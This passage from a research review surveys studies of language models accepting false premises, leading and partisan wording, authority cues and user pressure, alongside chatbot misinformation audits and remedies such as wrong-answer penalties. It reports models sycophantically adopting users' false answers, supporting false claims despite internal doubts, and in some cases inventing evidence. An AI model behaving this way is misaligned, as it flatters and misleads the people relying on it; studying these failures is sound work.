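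A bias toward "yes" also makes the table of beliefs harder to interpret. A model that said "yes" to every direct question would get exactly three of the six right, so the position would be placed in the weak group even if the model had learned it perfectly. The strong group contains only positions for which GPT-4o answered all six questions correctly, which required saying "no" to the false claim three times. Some of the rise from 9% to 53% may therefore reflect a tendency to reject false claims rather than better knowledge.

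For positions in the strong group, GPT-4o could give the right answer and denied the falsehood when asked about it directly. It still missed some of the falsehoods in loaded questions, probably because those questions were about voters and did little to prompt it to check the party's position.

### The exception for the AfD

One result goes against the idea that weak knowledge leads to accommodation. GPT-4o rejected 60.5% of the loaded falsehoods about the AfD, the most controversial of the four parties, compared with 39.9% for Die Linke and 26% for each of the other two. Stronger beliefs about the AfD explain much of this difference. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o had strong beliefs on about two-thirds of the AfD questions but only about a quarter of those on the CDU/CSU.

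Better knowledge doesn't explain the results where its belief was weak, though:

| Party (weak belief only) | Went along in all three answers | Rejected in all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 39.6% | 0% |
| SPD | 37.5% | 0% |
| CDU/CSU | 51.4% | 8.3% |
| AfD | 16.7% | 25.0% |

The AfD row is based on only about 24 questions, or four positions, so the result could easily be due to chance. If it isn't, GPT-4o may have been biased against the party, or it may have learned to challenge claims about the AfD from people who often do so in their writing. In the second case, heavy dispute about a subject might make a model more careful even when it has learned little about that subject.

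It might also make a model reject presuppositions whether they are true or false. To check, researchers would need to measure how often the model rejects true presuppositions about the AfD. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to questions with true presuppositions but did not analyse them.

### Plausible falsehoods get through more easily

The same three researchers ran a companion study, and the two studies make up the FLEX benchmark. The 1,104 prompts in the second study placed a politician at a rival party's conference instead of misstating a party's policy. One asked whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil of the SPD spoke at the CDU's conference. Sieker and colleagues meant these falsehoods to be blatant.

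GPT-4o rejected 84% of them and accepted 10%, a much better result than with the party positions. The smaller models did badly again, with Llama-3-8B accepting 50% and Mistral-7B accepting 92%.

GPT-4o accepted false premises much more often when they were plausible. Half the prompts described ordinary conference activities, such as giving a speech, and the other half described unlikely ones, such as karaoke or a magic show. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 18.1% of the ordinary prompts and 1.9% of the unlikely ones. It also did so less often when the two parties were far apart politically. The rate was 19.6% for visits between the SPD and Die Linke, compared with 4–5% for visits involving the AfD.

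Grammar mattered much less. GPT-4o accommodated 9–11% of the falsehoods whether the prompt was a plain question, contained a negation or used a word like "possibly". The rate ranged from 4% to 14% across seven kinds of expression that introduce presuppositions, and was highest for verbs such as "regret". However, the kind of expression had no significant overall effect once Sieker and colleagues took the other factors into account.

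These results help explain why loaded questions on obscure subjects are risky. Few documents would state that a politician did not give a particular speech, so a model has to judge the claim by what politicians usually do. In its reply about Klingbeil, GPT-4o did this by noting that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival party's conference. This approach works for odd claims but fails when a false claim is ordinary, and a model that knows little about the subject has no other way to check it.

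### A falsehood stated openly or slipped in

A direct question differs from a loaded one in two ways. It states the disputed claim openly, and it asks about that claim and nothing else. In September 2026, Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested several ways of putting a falsehood to Minerva-7B, an open model trained on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways:

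| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 |
| Claimed that everyone agrees on it | 4 |
| Cited an invented source for it | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Asked a question that suggested it | 1 |

One of the presupposing prompts was "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four kinds of prompt presented the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. On 16 facts, Minerva went wrong with the presupposition but not with the invented source, and the reverse happened only once, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Minerva also correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises.

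Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause here. Davide and Collovà decoded Minerva's internal activity and found the right answer among the ten most prominent words in all 18 cases. They then removed the part of the activity associated with the false word, both in these cases and in seven wrong answers from the other prompts. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random part corrected none.

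The experiment has an important flaw, however, because the presupposing prompts ask about something else, such as London's population, while the others ask about the disputed fact itself. The paper describes the question as identical across all five kinds of prompt, but that can't be true of the London example. The result may therefore have less to do with presupposition than with what the question asks for. A prompt asserting that London is the capital of France and then asking for London's population would separate the two effects.

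It's also unclear how many of the 18 answers were false. A reply that gave London's correct population and ignored the rest would leave the mistake uncorrected but contain no false statement, so it would count as truthful by TruthfulQA's standard.

A test of 25 facts on one small model can't show how common the problem is. The facts seem to have been easy, such as capital cities and who painted the Mona Lisa, which supports the idea that a model can accept a falsehood it could correct if the question is about something else. GPT-4o's failures on party positions it could otherwise identify reliably suggest the same.

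### Newer models

Larger tests show that newer models still accept many false assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests that took the claim for granted to different degrees. The weakest was a neutral question, and the strongest demanded an article supporting the claim, with evidence. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. The table gives the share of answers that disagreed with false claims, averaged over all five levels:

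| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Reasoning helped, but the models still left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged. At the strongest level of presupposition, they left 37–70% unchallenged. That level asks for a one-sided article, which a model may treat as a writing exercise, so it is not a fair test of loaded questions. The averages don't isolate the effect of presupposition either, because they include neutral questions, which presuppose nothing.

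Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning included doubts, but the answer still supported the claim. Most of these also contained small errors in the supporting evidence, and later steps built on those errors until the conclusion sounded confident. In 43% of the 240, the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it made up evidence.

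*Quantum-Audit* (2026) tests a specialised subject, quantum computing, with 350 ordinary open-ended questions and 350 that contain a false premise. One of the latter assumes that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, solves all of a much broader class of hard problems. The more recent models scored noticeably lower when they had to reject a premise:

| Model | False premises | Open-ended questions |
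|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 64.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 71.1% |

Models that knew more about the subject generally did better at both tasks, which fits the link between knowledge and resistance to false premises. But the two sets contain different questions, so the gap of 13 to 17 points can't be attributed to the false premises alone.

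Developers can probably reduce the problem through training. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a score of 80.0% for handling false premises honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%.

The differences between companies are also large. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions with nonsensical premises from fields such as law and medicine. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better on it than any other company's. Until the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. These scores may not carry over to the kind of question that misled GPT-4o, because a nonsensical premise is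 probably easier to spot than a plausible false one.

Popular chatbots have also done well on some political falsehoods. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard already tracks stories like these, so published corrections probably exist for many of them. That makes the test easier than a loaded question about a topic few people have written about.

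None of these newer tests checked whether a model knew a fact before asking it a question that assumed the opposite, so the evidence that weak knowledge and loaded wording reinforce each other still comes mainly from the study of GPT-4o in 2024. Repeating that study would be fairly simple, since it needs only direct and loaded questions about the same facts. The results would be even more informative if the study used an open model and counted how often the model's training text mentions each fact.

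## Partisan wording, leading questions and stated beliefs

A prompt can push a model towards one side more plainly than a loaded question, which hides a disputed claim in its assumptions. People on opposite sides of an argument use different words, so one person asks about "illegal immigrants" and another about "undocumented migrants". A leading question suggests its answer, as in "Isn't London the capital of France?" People also often state what they believe, or cite someone who supposedly knows.

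These studies measure different things. Experiments on political vocabulary score which side an answer takes, so they detect shifts in stance but don't show whether the answer is true. Experiments on leading questions and stated beliefs mostly use questions with a known right answer, so researchers can count errors. Some audits of public chatbots count false claims, one counts links to Russian state media, and another records how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories.

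### Words that belong to one side

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics, such as climate policy, abortion and the war in Ukraine. The questions were about the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They registered their predictions before collecting any data. Seven of the models have open weights, and the other three are closed models that the researchers added later.

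Each policy question had two versions that made the same proposal in different vocabulary. In one pair, the proposal is that the UK should provide military assistance. One version refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models answered either by choosing a point on a five-point scale or by writing up to 50 words. Three of the ten tested models then scored the written answers on the same scale. Across all models and both formats, the gap between the average scores for the two versions was 0.74 points.

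A second experiment gave the two sides different premises. One free-text question asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart asks how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs. Here the average gap was 1.14 points. The table shows the lowest and highest gap for any model in each group:

| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, open models | 0.51–1.55 | 0.27–0.92 |
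| Vocabulary, closed models | 0.16–1.01 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Premises, open models | 0.37–1.26 | 1.02–2.21 |
| Premises, closed models | 0.34–0.92 | 0.70–1.79 |

The researchers had predicted stronger effects in free text than in multiple choice. This was true of premises in eight of the ten models, but vocabulary had a stronger effect in multiple choice in nine. A likely reason is that a model writing freely can set out both sides, while a scale forces it to pick a position.

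A change of vocabulary alone sometimes moved an answer to the other side of the issue. In the open models this happened in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs, though the free-text figure depends a lot on which model does the scoring. In the closed models the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. Nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed its answer in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. People ordinarily read written answers from these closed models, so they should seldom see a change of vocabulary reverse the answer.

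These are shifts in stance, since whether the UK should send weapons is a matter of opinion. The results for premises are closer to evidence of false answers, because claims about taxes and wages can be wrong, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not check whether those claims were.

The premise results are also harder to interpret. In multiple choice, the model was asked to agree or disagree with the premise itself. A model that agreed with everything would agree both that immigrants pay in more than they receive and that immigration depresses wages. The scoring would count this as a large shift, even though the two statements could both be true. The vocabulary results don't have this problem, because both versions propose the same policy. In free text, the premises turn the prompts into loaded questions, and much of the shift may therefore be accommodation. The 50-word limit also leaves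 little room to dispute an assumption.

### Why answers follow the vocabulary

The vocabulary effect could come from the training text, as the persona hypothesis predicts, or the model could be inferring the user's politics from the wording and matching its answers to them.

The user's politics alone can also change a model's answers. In a third part of the experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before neutrally worded survey questions and changed only whether the user was liberal or conservative. The gap between the answers given to the two users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, about as large as the effects of vocabulary. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

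Agreement with the user is therefore a plausible explanation for the vocabulary effect, but the other explanation remains possible. The models may even treat the biography as a description of a writer to imitate. The researchers say they can't tell from their design which stage of training produces the shifts.

### Questions that name an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied questions with little political content from law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal example, someone wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts. The models had to classify it too, but their prompts often suggested an answer, such as "This is a consumer question, right?"

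The researchers introduced the slant at three levels. At the first, the question names an answer. At the second, it comes with a premise that draws attention to evidence for one answer, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop. The third level combines the two. These are the multiple-choice accuracies for four of the nine open models:

| Model | Names the right answer | Names a wrong answer | Misleading premise only | Misleading premise and names a wrong answer |
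|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 78.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 76.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

On neutral questions, the nine models scored 55–62%. Naming a wrong answer lowered most models' accuracy and naming the right one raised it, so the high scores in the first column partly reflect agreement with the suggestion rather than knowledge. Larger models depended less on the suggestion. The gap between the first two columns is 50 points for the smaller Llama and 6 for the larger one.

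Puzzlingly, accuracy was higher on questions with only a misleading premise than on neutral questions. Adding a misleading premise to a question that named a wrong answer also raised accuracy slightly in eight of the nine models. The way Kim and colleagues built the questions may partly explain this. In their legal example, the yes-or-no question with only the misleading premise still names the right answer, because it asks whether this is a courts question. If the multiple-choice versions do the same, the third column is weak evidence of how well models resist a misleading premise.

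The paper also reports that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. This is less bad than it sounds, because each case had more than 54 versions and half of them were negated, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?", where it's unclear what a bare "no" means. Some of the categories also overlap (a dispute with a shop is arguably a consumer matter too), so a wrong category is an error but often only slightly false.

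### Nineteen ways to state one falsehood

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested clear-cut falsehoods in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,462 simple facts, such as countries' capitals and books' authors, and worded a false version of each in 19 ways. They analysed 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they used only the facts it got right when the prompt contained no false claim.

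After each false claim came a yes-or-no question, either about the true answer or about the false one. A model had accepted the claim if it answered "no" to the true answer and "yes" to the false one, and had resisted it if it did the reverse. With $C$ acceptances and $M$ cases of resistance, the measure is

$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

Du and colleagues ranked the 19 forms by this rate within each model and then averaged the ranks. Ten forms stood out from what chance would produce:

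| More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") | A counterfactual ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany...") |
| A command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") | Someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") |
| Formal language | A weak claim ("might be") |
| An appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook...") | A leading question ("Isn't London the capital of France?") |
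| A supposition ("Suppose London is the capital of France") | |
| An emotional appeal | |

Some of these acceptances are not really mistakes. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", "yes" is a reasonable answer to whether London is the capital. A command to remember something may also look like an instruction to play along. The rate therefore measures how often a model goes along with a prompt, which does not always mean stating a falsehood.

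Leading questions were among the least persuasive forms in this experiment, whereas naming a wrong answer had a large effect on Kim and colleagues' models. The difference may come from how much the models knew. Those in this experiment had already answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues' models scored only 55–62% on the neutral questions. This fits the earlier evidence that slanted wording has the most effect when a model's knowledge is weak, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to confirm this explanation.

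Presuppositions had a middling persuasive effect. That supports the suspicion that Davide and Collovà's presupposing prompts misled Minerva mainly because they asked about something other than the disputed fact. A presupposition seems to lose its advantage when the question is about the disputed fact itself, as it was here.

Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones, but post-trained Qwen models accepted many at every size. Models without post-training were usually at least as easy to persuade as their post-trained versions, so training on users' ratings can't be the only reason models agree with stated claims. Pretraining probably encourages this agreement too, since documents seldom state something and then contradict it in the next sentence.

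### A verified source and a confident user

An appeal to authority and a user's own opinion are different kinds of evidence, and models respond to them differently. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions along with a wrong answer. Sometimes a note attributed the answer to "the verified source". At other times the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the share of wrong answers in five of the models:

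| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In seven of the eight models, the source note overturned 45–88% of the answers that were correct without it. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, it overturned 0.6%. The gap between source and user was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

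"Verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", so the wording may account for part of the gap. In the five open models, a hedged note from a source overturned fewer answers than a verified one. Kumar and Chopra also tested three models with the same claim in both conditions, changing only the description of the speaker from "a verified expert source" to "the user". A gap of 20 to 50 points remained. Who makes the claim evidently matters, although only the expert source was described as verified.

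They then looked for a difference inside four of the open models. They computed one direction in the models' activity associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6.

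The separation is less clean in other models such as OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions also point almost the same way in these models, so a model probably responds to endorsement in general, with a smaller part of the response depending on who is speaking.

Researchers call a model's habit of agreeing with its users sycophancy, and developers train against it. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 seem to have little of it on trivia, but a false note still misled them. They trusted an unsupported claim of verification over an answer they already had right. Deferring to a source is often sensible, because a chatbot needs sources to learn about anything that happened after its training.

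### Whether a right answer survives contradiction

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested how eight small open models respond when a user keeps rejecting a correct answer. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. Over as many as four turns, the user contradicted the answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally cited an authority. The models adopted the false answer in 51.7% to 95.9% of cases.

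The researchers then asked the question again, either within the same conversation or in a new one:

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Then right in the same conversation | Then right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

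The last column confirms that the models had not lost the fact, as expected, since their weights did not change. They differed in whether they could get back to it. The small Llama and the DeepSeek model gave in about equally often, but the DeepSeek model returned to the right answer every time and Llama almost never did. A test that counted only how often models give in would miss this difference.

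The two repeat questions also differed in wording, which could explain part of the gap, so Dutta and colleagues reran 46 of Llama's cases with identical final questions. Llama answered 16 correctly with the full conversation and 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Dutta and colleagues found no such reliable difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they checked.

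How the conversation records the false claim also affects how often models repeat it. Across two models, 70 of 167 later answers repeated the falsehood when the conversation asserted the claim and included the model's agreement. Only 13 did so when the conversation quoted the claim and marked it as unverified. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the unverified label itself.

How often the models gave in depended heavily on how the user argued. Two of the authors each wrote six alternative ways of pressing the false answer in a single message. On average, these persuaded the models 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard wording, though the most persuasive alternative worked 8 points more often than the standard wording on one Qwen model. The high rates in the table are therefore specific to the standard wording. They also come from compressed models with at most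 9 billion parameters, each of which answered no more than 21% of the original questions well enough to qualify.

### What NewsGuard's audits measure

Laboratory results may not carry over to the chatbots people use, because companies keep changing them and most now let them search the web. NewsGuard, which ran the tests of pro-China claims, regularly audits major chatbots, but each audit covers only ten false claims that are spreading online at the time. According to Euronews (2025), one prompt for each claim is neutral and another is "leading", which for NewsGuard means that it assumes the claim is true. Most of its leading prompts are therefore loaded questions.

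According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. They also debunked the claims more often, in 65% of responses, up from 51%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which fell from 31% of responses to zero. In January 2026, the false share was a little over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

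These totals don't isolate the effect of wording. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers among 330 responses in June 2025. That total can't show whether leading questions did worse than neutral ones, because a third of the prompts, which would have produced about 110 of the responses, imitate people who want to spread the false claim. NewsGuard's 40% "fail rate" for that month also includes 38 responses that avoided the question without stating anything false.

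A 2026 audit of Mistral's chatbot did separate results by prompt type. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports an error rate of about 10% on neutral prompts and far worse performance on adversarial ones. This comparison is more useful than the headline totals, though it still rests on ten claims.

NewsGuard defends the leading prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that real users often arrive with assumptions and want a chatbot to confirm them. That's fair, but nobody knows how often this happens. NewsGuard also explains that the audits test claims in the month they spread, before much reliable coverage exists. The results therefore reflect both sparse coverage and slanted wording, and can't be read as a general error rate. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that chatbots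 need better information.

### Russian state media and conspiracy theories

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, compared chatbots' responses to neutral and slanted questions about the war in Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) covers 300 responses from four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to slanted questions and 24% of responses to prompts that demanded sources for a fixed view. Only two of the links came from the Pravda network.

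In the Pravda study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots cited the network's sites more often to warn about a claim than to support it, so a citation doesn't show that a chatbot repeated a false claim. The neutral and slanted questions also differ in content. One neutral question is whether NATO countries disagree about the war, and its slanted counterpart is why NATO started it. Each percentage comes from 100 responses to translations of five questions, so the difference between 11% and 18% could easily be chance. The last group of prompts were requests for material to support a claim, most of them written as if by a journalist, so one would expect more links of every kind.

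*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) found that wording had almost no effect on how chatbots answered questions about conspiracy theories. In November 2024, the researchers asked several popular chatbots about nine theories. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that the US government planned the September 11 attacks, and four were new. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of responses to leading questions and 73% of responses to neutral ones. They stayed non-committal slightly less often after leading questions (14%) than after neutral ones (18%).

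The small difference in favour of leading questions may come from the content of the neutral ones. One neutral question is why people think the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was staged, which a chatbot can answer truthfully by describing the belief. The leading question "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" is harder to answer without accepting or correcting the claim. The audit records how chatbots responded, not whether each statement was true, so an answer that didn't counter a theory wasn't necessarily false.

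Other tests of recent falsehoods have had conflicting results. In June 2026 Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six identified the falsehood. The question was one of 30 in the test that Huo reported, in which the chatbots mostly did well. In the same week, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles correcting them.

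### Whether controversy itself causes errors

Models can give false answers even when a subject isn't controversial. In experiments on trivia, they accepted false claims about facts as undisputed as the capital of France when a user asserted the claims or a note labeled them as verified.

Controversy might still make matters worse. To find out, researchers would have to frame controversial and uncontroversial claims in the same way and compare the errors. None of these studies did so:

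| Study | What it counts | Controversial topics | Uncontroversial topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Political stance | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers | No | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Accepted false claims | No | Yes |
| Kumar and Chopra | Wrong answers | No | Yes |
| Dutta and colleagues | Adopted false answers | No | Yes |
| NewsGuard | Repeated false claims | Yes | No |
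| Maristany de las Casas | Citations of Russian state-linked sources | Yes | No |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Types of response | Yes | No |

Comparing one row with another doesn't help, because the models, the questions and the definitions of an error all differ.

Differences within the studies of controversial topics suggest no simple link between how contested a topic is and how easily models go wrong on it. Vocabulary shifted stance by 1.10 points on Gaza and 1.01 on gun control but only 0.28 on immigration, which is also controversial. Chatbots countered theories about September 11 and Barack Obama's birthplace more consistently than claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that developers had built specific safeguards for the older political theories. GPT-4o also rejected more falsehoods about the AfD than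 about less controversial parties. Disputes over notorious falsehoods may have produced enough corrections, or drawn enough attention from developers, to protect the model.

Controversy is more likely to cause false answers indirectly than by itself. A model can learn a subject poorly when its sources disagree, and political disputes supply the partisan words and assumptions that push an answer to one side. Coverage of breaking news is also sparse, whether or not the subject is political. An uncontroversial subject with the same problems might produce just as many errors, but chatbot audits rarely test such subjects.

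Tests of partisan vocabulary need a separate control, since there are no partisan terms for facts like capital cities. Researchers could use pairs such as "cheap" and "affordable", which express disapproval or approval without signaling a political side. If these words changed a model's recommendations as much as political terms change its stance, the effect would come from the words' tone rather than their politics.

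The test is easier to design for factual errors. Researchers could choose controversial and uncontroversial facts that appear about equally often in an open model's training text and check that the model answers neutral questions about both equally well. They could then put the same falsehoods into leading questions, loaded questions and assertions. If the controversial facts still produced more false answers, controversy would be contributing to the errors beyond the effects of weak knowledge and slanted wording.

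## What reduces these errors, and what each remedy costs

Each remedy acts on one cause of false answers and does little about the others. A penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from guessing a stranger's birthday, but it doesn't supply the birthday, and a model that confidently believes a myth will go on repeating it. The remedies also have costs of their own:

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
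|---|---|---|
| Tests reward guessing | Take off points for wrong answers | The model withholds some right answers |
| The model lacks a fact or can't recall it | Let it search the web or read documents | The documents may conflict or be wrong |
| The question assumes a falsehood | Check the assumptions before answering | The model disputes some true assumptions |
| Sources disagree | Give several accounts | A settled fact can look open |

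### Penalties for wrong answers

Under ordinary scoring, a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, $t$, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and it loses points for a wrong answer.

The size of the penalty follows from the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

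$$p - c(1-p).$$

This is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. For the model to gain by answering exactly when $p > t$, we need $c/(1+c) = t$, which gives

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% sure then expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points from answering, so it should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that contradicts their formula and would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 requires 9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary scoring, with no penalty.

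Penalties can change which models look good. OpenAI's o4-mini, which got more than three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong, would average below −0.5 points per question with a threshold of 0.5, and below −2 with a threshold of 0.75. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero. The comparison is a little unfair because o4-mini might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

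That is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly. If the instructions give it, a model that can judge how likely its answers are to be right can do best at every threshold. If they don't, how cautious a model should be to score best depends on the hidden penalty. They also want established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to include the penalties, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers this way, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

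The rule helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model will keep answering and lose points, and it may not improve unless developers also use the penalties in training. Contested coverage is a harder problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model's confidence in a falsehood reflects the share of training text that supports it. The model abstains if that share is 60%, but gives the false answer if it is 90%.

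### The right answers that abstention loses

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it declines to answer any of them, which avoids 30 wrong answers but loses 70 right ones. On questions where its confidence is just below the threshold, it loses almost three right answers for every wrong one it avoids. With a threshold of 90%, it loses nearly nine.

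The penalty therefore also sets how many right answers are worth losing to prevent one mistake. A penalty of nine may be reasonable for questions about drug doses but much too high for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies by problem, application and user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

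Real models also lose right answers by abstaining, as happened with four models that abstained when their own two answers disagreed. In Jung and Gonen's tests, caution about invented things was also associated with declining questions about rare real ones. It's unclear how many right answers were lost, since the models might have got many of the rare questions wrong. But a model that abstains before reasoning may withhold a rare fact it could have recalled.

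### Retrieved documents that conflict

When a model abstains, the user gets no answer. Retrieval can provide one. Software searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored the fact. This should help most with facts like birthdays, where one reliable page is enough, and it helps least in a data void, where a search can find only unreliable pages.

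Retrieval also moves the problem of contested coverage from the training text to the prompt. Liu and Roth survey studies showing that even a little misinformation among the retrieved documents can make answers much worse. Among these studies, Xie and colleagues found that models often favour retrieved claims that agree with what they learned in training, so a model that has learned a falsehood may disregard a page that corrects it. Wan and colleagues found that on controversial questions, models choose evidence mainly for its relevance to the question and often ignore whether it cites scientific work or has a neutral tone.

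A model could at least report that its documents disagree. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether 12 models do this by placing two contradictory sentences in a collection of real news articles and asking about the disputed fact. In one collection, for example, one article names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, Cinderfax, and another names John Ashwren. The articles were in two of five languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), and the collections ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 words.

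Each model answered 2,400 such questions at each length. These are the counts for five of them:

| Model | Gave both names (1,000 words) | Gave both names (25,000 words) | Gave neither name (25,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 0 | 178 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0 | 0 | 1,061 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | 0 | 1,316 |

No model gave both names more than 1% of the time at either length. Because the models failed even on the short collections, the cause can't be that they overlooked one of the sentences in a long text. The mixture of languages doesn't explain the failures either, because the results were much the same when all the articles were in one language.

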